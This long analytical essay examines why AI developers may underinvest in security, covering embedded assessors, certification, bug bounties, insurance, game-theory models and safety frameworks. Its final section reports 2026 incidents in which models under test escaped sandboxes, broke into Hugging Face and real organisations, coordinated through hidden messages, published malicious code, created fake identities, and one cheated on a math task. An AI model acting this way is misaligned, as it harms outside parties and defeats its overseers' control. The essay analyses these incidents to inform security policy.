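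The first results appeared on 5 November. They concern how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research rather than security, but they show what an assessor of this kind can and can't reveal. Anthropic stated in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models concerned was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

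The company expressed more confidence publicly than privately. An outsider with access noticed the difference, which no reader of the public report could have done. This is good evidence that disclosure alone isn't enough.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say where they rested on redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR instead of the developer.

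*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and also objects that METR's team is too small and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. However, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

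The November reports are evidence against the idea that METR is too friendly to criticise Anthropic, but they don't resolve the concern about assessors' authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can send its assessors away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

Assessors can also test security directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Nearly all systems have flaws, so a customer can't tell from this finding whether Anthropic's had more than a rival's.

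OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo has a team of six there for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessments' subjects as alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's controls and whether OpenAI would detect it. That work is relevant to the danger of a model escaping, but it provides very little evidence about whether an outsider could steal the weights.

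The terms give OpenAI more control than the word "embedded" suggests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

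Mowshowitz thinks this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, but is glad it is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Both reactions seem right. A company can also narrow the access it grants voluntarily. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, after their leaders had publicly promised editorial independence. The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but one of Reuters' sources pointed out that assessors may need a lab's most closely guarded information to judge a model's risk.

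### When sellers choose their own examiners

Weak certificates can mislead buyers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), Edelman studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, did little to check whether a site deserved its seal. Using test data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software, Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A rival seal with stricter entry conditions didn't show this pattern.

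The lemons example suggests why. If a third of insecure products get the certificate, a certified product sells for 110. At that price, the maker of a secure product earns nothing, while the maker of an insecure one earns 35 with a certificate instead of 5 without it. Makers of insecure products therefore gain the most from the certificate and will try hardest to get it.

How lenient an evaluator is often depends on who hires it. Anderson's 2001 paper describes government-backed schemes for evaluating security products in which the vendor chose and paid the laboratory, so vendors had a reason to look for the one that would ask the fewest questions. Laboratories could lose their licences for cutting corners, but Anderson had been involved in several disputed cases and thought the scheme had worked satisfactorily in none of them.

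This old problem was central to an argument over a draft federal law in October 2026. Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out its main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, such as a major cyberattack, would have to report it within 72 hours.

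Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves without a licence, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains such requirements. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Both bills would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws, so the Illinois audits might never take place.

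The ban on payment by results wouldn't stop what Bullock describes, because an evaluator that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed. Licensing would help by setting a minimum standard and giving the evaluator a licence it could lose. Anderson's experience suggests that this isn't enough while the company being evaluated still picks its evaluator. A light rule at the start also has some merit, since few organisations can do this work and a slow licensing office might keep out new ones that the field needs.

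Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill, saying it translated existing proposals and left out some of what the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people read a circulated bill as what its author is asking for. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was too imprecise and would change. Despite the criticism, Hashim said the draft had good provisions on developers' own security.

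Changing who picks and pays the auditor has worked for pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Software security is much harder to measure than pollution, so re-checking would be less reliable, but random assignment and pooled pay don't depend on good measurement. Anthropic seems to accept the principle. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture to assess it, the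 company added that pooled or government funding would be better.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and it puts a rough price on a system's security. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000. If many skilled people look for a flaw worth that reward and nobody claims it, finding one probably costs more than $100,000. The same offer would be expensive for a developer with weak defences, because paying for twenty such flaws would cost $2 million. A large bounty is therefore a better signal of security than a certificate that anyone can buy.

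An unclaimed bounty is only limited evidence that a system is secure. Perhaps nobody looked for flaws, or someone found one and sold it to a government for more than the reward. Bounty programmes also normally forbid tricking employees or breaking into buildings, which a thief might do. The reward is only a tenth of the $1 million that an SL3 attacker can spend on one operation, so an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of protection against criminal syndicates and almost no evidence of protection against states. The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Because AI models can now break into hardened practice networks so cheaply, a reward that no human claimed last year is weak evidence of security this year.

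### Insurance

Lior argues in *Insuring AI* (2022) that insurers could help regulate AI by charging less to companies that take better care. An insurer can inspect a developer in confidence, and unlike an auditor, it loses its own money if its judgment is wrong. Outsiders would then learn something about the developer's security from a low premium or a high coverage limit, without seeing the details.

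However, an insurer prices only the losses it covers, which are mostly the developer's own losses and legal liabilities. In the earlier worked example, spending the extra 68 million on security that society would want lowers a perfectly fair premium from about 32 million to 10 million. The developer would save only 22 million, so it wouldn't spend the money. Insurance can make the developer's private risk visible, but outsiders still bear their own losses unless the law makes the developer liable for them.

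Insurers also lack the data to set such a premium. They can estimate the risk of car accidents because there are millions of them, but there are too few known thefts of frontier weights to do the same. Policies may also not cover attacks by the worst attackers. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks severe enough to cripple a country's ability to function.

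Insurance has largely failed to improve cybersecurity, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that it will do better for AI. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), which they wrote with Daniel Woods, found one reason for the failure. After a breach, lawyers often run the investigation and discourage written findings, because a plaintiff might obtain them in court. As a result, neither the insurer nor anyone else can learn which defences failed.

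### What corporate customers ask for

Large companies ask suppliers for evidence of their security. A bank that wants to use an AI model will typically ask for a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate, a summary of recent penetration tests and answers to a long questionnaire. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, such as who can log in and how the company handles incidents. In the fuller version, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over several months. Customers usually read the report under a confidentiality agreement. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer these documents to business customers.

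The documents have familiar weaknesses. The supplier hires the auditor and defines the system to be examined, and neither document rates how capable an attacker the defences would stop. Customers most want to know who can read their data, how long the developer keeps it, whether it is used for training and how soon they would hear of a breach.

Customers have less evidence about the security of agents, but they can do more for themselves. A SOC 2 report usually lists controls that the customer must operate, and for an agent these include some of the most important ones, such as limits on which files and accounts it may reach. ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, covers whether a company has a process for assessing AI risks, not whether a particular agent resists manipulation. But a customer can test that by trying to manipulate the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an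 email it will read. The lemons argument is therefore weaker for agents than for a developer's internal systems, at least where the customer has the skill to run such tests.

Ordinary customers have little reason to care how well a developer protects its model weights, because their service carries on as before if a foreign intelligence service copies the model. They therefore have little reason to notice that neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 contains requirements written specifically for weights. Suppose that the extra 35 in the worked example protects only the weights, and that buyers value both products at 80. Even a perfect label would then change nothing, because buyers still wouldn't pay more for the secure product. Customers' demands for security protect weights mainly by accident, when the same logins and networks guard both the weights and the customers' data. Most of the people who would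 benefit from knowing how well a developer guards its weights are not its customers. A buyer such as a defence ministry is an exception, because the stolen model might be used to attack its networks.

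## How competition between developers affects security

Strong security takes time as well as money, so a developer that wants better security than its customers ask for still has to consider its rivals. Researchers work more slowly on isolated computers, and a developer that holds back a model until its defences are ready may see a competitor release first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, described each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories see that pressure from the inside, but they had some reason to stress it because they were also asking the US government to support ways of slowing the whole industry.

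### Two developers and two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose strong or basic security without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first in each pair.

| | B chooses strong | B chooses basic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A chooses strong** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A chooses basic** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If developer B chooses strong security, developer A gets 6 by doing the same and 8 by choosing basic security and releasing first. If B chooses basic security, A gets 2 from strong security and 4 from basic. A does better with basic security whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both choose basic security and get 4, although each would get 6 if both chose strong security.

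Basic security gives A 2 more than strong security in both columns, so A would choose it even with proof that B had chosen strong security. The rewards would have to change for A to choose strong security. A penalty of more than 2 for basic security would be enough, as would a contract worth more than 2 that only secure developers could win. Somebody would still have to check which developers qualified.

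Now suppose that two secure developers get 8 each, perhaps because governments and cautious customers buy more from an industry they trust. Suppose also that a developer with basic security gets only 6 against a secure rival, because it loses some of those customers. The other payoffs stay the same. If p is the probability that the rival chooses strong security, the average payoffs are:

- strong security: 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p
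- basic security: 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p

In this game, a developer does better with strong security if p, its confidence that its rival will choose strong security, is more than 50%. At 40%, basic security has the higher expected payoff, 4.8 compared with 4.4. If an inspector's report raised p to 90%, strong security would have the higher expected payoff, 7.4 compared with 5.8. Verification can be enough to give a developer reason to choose strong security, without payments or punishment. Assessors who work inside AI companies could therefore be useful to the companies' rivals as well as to buyers.

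Agreement gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and strong security is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely that all four have it too. If each rival is 80% likely to be secure, independently of the others, the chance that all four are secure is only 41%. A single rival that refuses inspection can keep that chance below 50% even if the other three are certain to be secure.

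Developers also face the same choice again with each new model, which can make verification useful even in the first game. Suppose each developer chooses strong security until it catches the other with basic security, then chooses basic security permanently. A developer that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so strong security is the better choice if each round matters at least half as much as the one before. A developer that expects the next model to decide the race won't give later rounds that much weight.

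Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes competition can reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Rewards like this would move developers from the first game towards the second. But recruits can learn about a company's published research far more easily than about how it guards its weights, so the reward for that kind of security is probably small. Amodei also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

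### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards they intend to have when their models reach certain dangerous capabilities. In several of these frameworks, the safeguards depend partly on what other developers do.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the developer may or must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
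| OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards if this adds little to the overall risk, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Is free not to adopt the protections it recommends |
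| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or every close rival has strong safeguards | Must delay its most capable models until it can argue that the risk is contained, or until it matches those rivals |

Google DeepMind's clause was the loosest, since it presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and set no conditions for departing from them. OpenAI's clause set a minimum, so if two developers both followed it, neither could let its safeguards become weaker than the other's. However, a developer that followed it could still weaken its safeguards almost to the level of its least careful rival's.

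The three older clauses required strong safeguards by default and let the developer relax them if rivals were careless. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a lower default and requires more only if rivals are careful or far behind. A developer that can't confirm what its rivals are doing therefore has to keep its safeguards under OpenAI's clause, but never takes on the stricter duty under Anthropic's. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies, and says it will use its best judgment. In the second game, two developers that each waited for proof of the other's security would both stay at 4.

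Version 3.4 requires a delay only for "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone. A second duty to delay applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or are about to, can make that argument themselves. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

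Neither duty covers what is probably the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak or unknown security. Anthropic may already be in that position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The duty that comes with a clear lead also covers imminent models, so the company's determination brings that duty closer to applying. But Amodei wrote later in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody will soon follow.

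### What Anthropic changed in 2026

The first versions of Anthropic's policy required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone.

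Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite kept Anthropic's existing ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 in May 2025, shortly before announcing that it met the standard. It said it did so because the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, or from sabotage by the AI itself, and much less from stolen weights.

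The next step up in security is now only a recommendation. The policy suggests that developers will probably need security roughly equivalent to SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, claimed that standards such as SL5 are not currently possible. That would be a good reason for a developer not to promise SL5 alone, but it is a weaker reason not to promise SL4, the level the policy names. The recommendation is also a little inconsistent, because it calls for a strong argument that even the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, and stopping those states' top-priority operations takes SL5 on RAND's scale.

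Anthropic's plans for what it will do alone, once a model can automate AI research, are less specific. It plans to fund ambitious research into new kinds of security, keep central logs of all critical development work, and have AI search those logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. Anthropic has published a roadmap with goals for this work, and it grades its progress publicly but doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. It has met some of them. The security research projects had begun by April 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company finished an automated system for finding holes in its biological-weapons safeguards, about three months early.

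None of the policy's thresholds concerns hacking. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped the references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. A model could therefore break into hardened networks without triggering any recommendation for stronger protection of its weights, unless it also crossed another threshold. Omitting hacking from a policy on catastrophic risk is defensible if hacking is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the policy then does little to address the danger of a stolen model that is very good at hacking and crosses none of the thresholds.

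Anthropic has revised the text four times since February. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 redefined the research threshold, on which the duties to delay depend. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would not count this threshold as crossed if AI had dramatically sped up progress but the overall pace was still steady or slowing. The company acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

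One can read Anthropic's rewrite as more candid than its old promise to pause. That promise was conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not follow. If the company now goes ahead with a dangerous model mainly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must explain this in a published report approved by its board and the Trust.

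The November filing fits this reading, since Anthropic declared the threshold met after doing so no longer committed it to a pause. However, a company selling shares also has strong legal reasons not to hide important facts from investors.

Others see Anthropic's withdrawal of its public promise to pause as a retreat. The promise had made it embarrassing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it before rivals had forced it to. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without adding reports like Anthropic's. They also point out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its safety goals.

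Candour better explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because pausing alone can let a less careful rival take the lead. It explains Anthropic's approach to security less well, because hiring more guards and security engineers costs mostly money and doesn't stop the company from training its next model. Weak security at rival companies reduces the public benefit of Anthropic's security but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic could have committed to a minimum security budget without contradicting anything it said about collective action.

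### Delays that nobody required

Competition does not always stop a developer from slowing down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded from the company's share prospectus that it would not slow its progress unless the rest of the industry did too. But a month later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purpose was to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

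This pause is roughly what the old policy would have required. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause when its safeguards weren't ready, the company paused without being obliged to. That counts against reading the policy rewrite as a simple retreat. It also means that, by Anthropic's own standard, its security had fallen behind its training schedule.

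How much the company gave up is less clear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods.

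The same essay announced that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that continuing this through the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that what a developer stops doing matters more than how long it stops.

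If a six-week delay sets a developer back only a few days of progress, it is weak evidence that developers will make large sacrifices for security, but it also suggests that some security takes less time than people fear. In the second game, a secure developer gets 2 against a rival with basic security. If its real payoff were above 4, strong security would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no verification would be needed. The estimate doesn't show whether the payoff is that high, because it measures dangerous capabilities and not sales, and a product released six weeks late could lose customers permanently.

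Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay was real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Both have a point, and answering the question would require access to the training schedule.

A third reader of StanislavKrym's post wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. Such a delay can have a commercial reason, because customers notice when a model behaves badly. They rarely notice when its weights are poorly protected, so such a delay would be little evidence that a developer would wait to improve that protection.

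Anthropic was in or near the lead, where a delay does a developer the least harm. A developer with a three-month lead can delay by six weeks and still be ahead, while one already behind may lose its remaining customers if it delays. The leader also has the most to fear from theft, since a stolen copy of its model would let a rival catch up at once. Amodei argues that a company in the lead has more power to pull others towards good practice, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's delay is therefore weak evidence of what a developer in fourth place would do.

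Anthropic's reputation was at stake too. Two days before the announcement, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had sold shares to the public for the first time. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news. Still, if safety improves a company's standing with investors or recruits, the market supplies some of the incentive that the first game leaves out, but only for measures that the company can announce.

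The threat of regulation may also have mattered. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed federal legislation. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were building at the time and that control of Washington was about to shift. A company can then gain by showing that it already follows the rules it recommends, or by making stricter ones seem unnecessary. To the extent that this was the motive, the delay shows that the prospect of government action changes what developers do, which supports intervention rather than leaving security to the market.

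The political scientist David Karpf had already argued that voluntary restraint of this kind is not enough. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responded to a September essay in which Amodei called for slower progress. Karpf objected that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale of shares, and that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November delay partly answers the first objection, since Anthropic gave something up, but it doesn't answer the second, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time.

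## Have AI developers underinvested in security?

The incentives AI developers face suggest that they underinvest in security. Their breach records can't confirm or rule this out, because even the right amount of spending leaves some risk of a breach, and the most capable thieves leave few traces.

A failure that a cheap, well-established measure would have prevented is better evidence of underinvestment than a breach alone, and so is a gap between the security a developer says it needs and the security it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer underinvests. If 80% of developers that underinvest suffer a breach in a given year, and 50% of those that don't, news of a breach raises that probability to only 62%. Now suppose that 50% of the underinvestors and 10% of the others suffer a breach that a cheap standard measure would have stopped.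 News of a breach like that raises the probability to 83%.

Hindsight can make this test too harsh. After almost any breach, somebody can name a cheap measure that would have stopped it, but the developer would have had to choose that measure in advance from hundreds of others. A fairer test is whether the measure was already normal practice or the developer already used it elsewhere.

### Leaks, intruders and insiders

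*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that predates the summer's incidents, describes three lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, a wrong setting in the software Anthropic uses to publish web pages revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before the company intended. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for offering the model to selected organisations.

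The group could use the model, which is less serious than copying its weights because Anthropic can cut off a user but can't recall a copy. Still, Anthropic was restricting the model's release, and a restricted release is only as secure as the least careful organisation with access. Controlling what contractors can reach is ordinary security practice, so this lapse is better evidence of underinvestment than most.

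In October, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

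On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November.

The two October cases reveal little about how well the companies guard their model weights. A company can reasonably protect its payroll less heavily than its weights, which are its most valuable asset, and a hidden microphone threatens know-how more than weights. But the Cathedral case suggests that a small company with AI agents can get into parts of a frontier developer's network that hold customers' details, which the developer has its own commercial reasons to protect.

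### Models that left their test environments

The most serious incident of the year began in an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. Developers run such tests by giving a model practice targets in a sandbox, an isolated set of virtual computers, with the safeguards for customers switched off. In July 2026, the models being tested got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data, while looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. An unreleased research model did most of this. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

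The models got out through a shared software service by exploiting flaws that even its maker didn't know about. But OpenAI had already had several warnings. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving one another messages on the service since 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the service in this way. According to the technical report published with OpenAI's August post, the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

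The agents' activity took the service down on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response did not understand what the messages meant. The models were back on the internet a day later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July, about eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access.

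OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran it, had left an internet connection open. The models had been told that they had no internet access.

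In the case with the worst consequences, the model took login details and accessed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real machines. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used login details collected there to get further into the company's systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

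UK AISI reported a similar incident on 4 August. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse protections disabled, took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to win approval for it, but the project's developer refused the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

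OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filtering around its training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

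OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes offline training environments with several layers of isolation, which the company's strongest models then attacked to find weaknesses. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out controls under which frontier training has no live internet access and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release.

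OpenAI has disclosed or confirmed several smaller incidents too. TechSpot reports that in June one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. Other agents found developers' keys online and used them to access US Census Bureau data. An internal model published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task.

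### Would older security standards have prevented the test failures?

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026), published in Lawfare in November, argues that the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. Thallam denies that the models outsmarted their developers. If Thallam is right, the incidents are stronger evidence of underinvestment in security than they would be if the models had done so.

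Anthropic's own account largely supports this. The company wrote that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them and reviewed the records more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. The six bad runs were about one in every 23,500, so a random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Anthropic found all three incidents by the second day of its full review in July. Knowing by then what to look for helped, but Anthropic clearly could have checked every run automatically. A similar review in May would probably have caught the earliest intrusions.

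Thallam's argument fits OpenAI less well. No standard can require a company to patch a flaw that nobody knows about, and OpenAI's models combined several such flaws. Agents in separate tests also shared discoveries and divided up the work, which OpenAI calls the first known case of an automated collective attacking without authorisation. A conventional security team would have had little reason to plan for agents under test organising themselves. Another model found a way out in September, despite the first round of repairs. OpenAI then attacked its own new defences and found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

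This is a good reply about the first escape, but it doesn't explain why the escape went so far. Conventional security practice assumes that some defences will fail, so it calls for several independent layers of defence, giving each program only the access it needs, and acting on alerts. But OpenAI had given many of its test programs the same login details for the shared service, and one of the flaws the models used against its research computers was already public.

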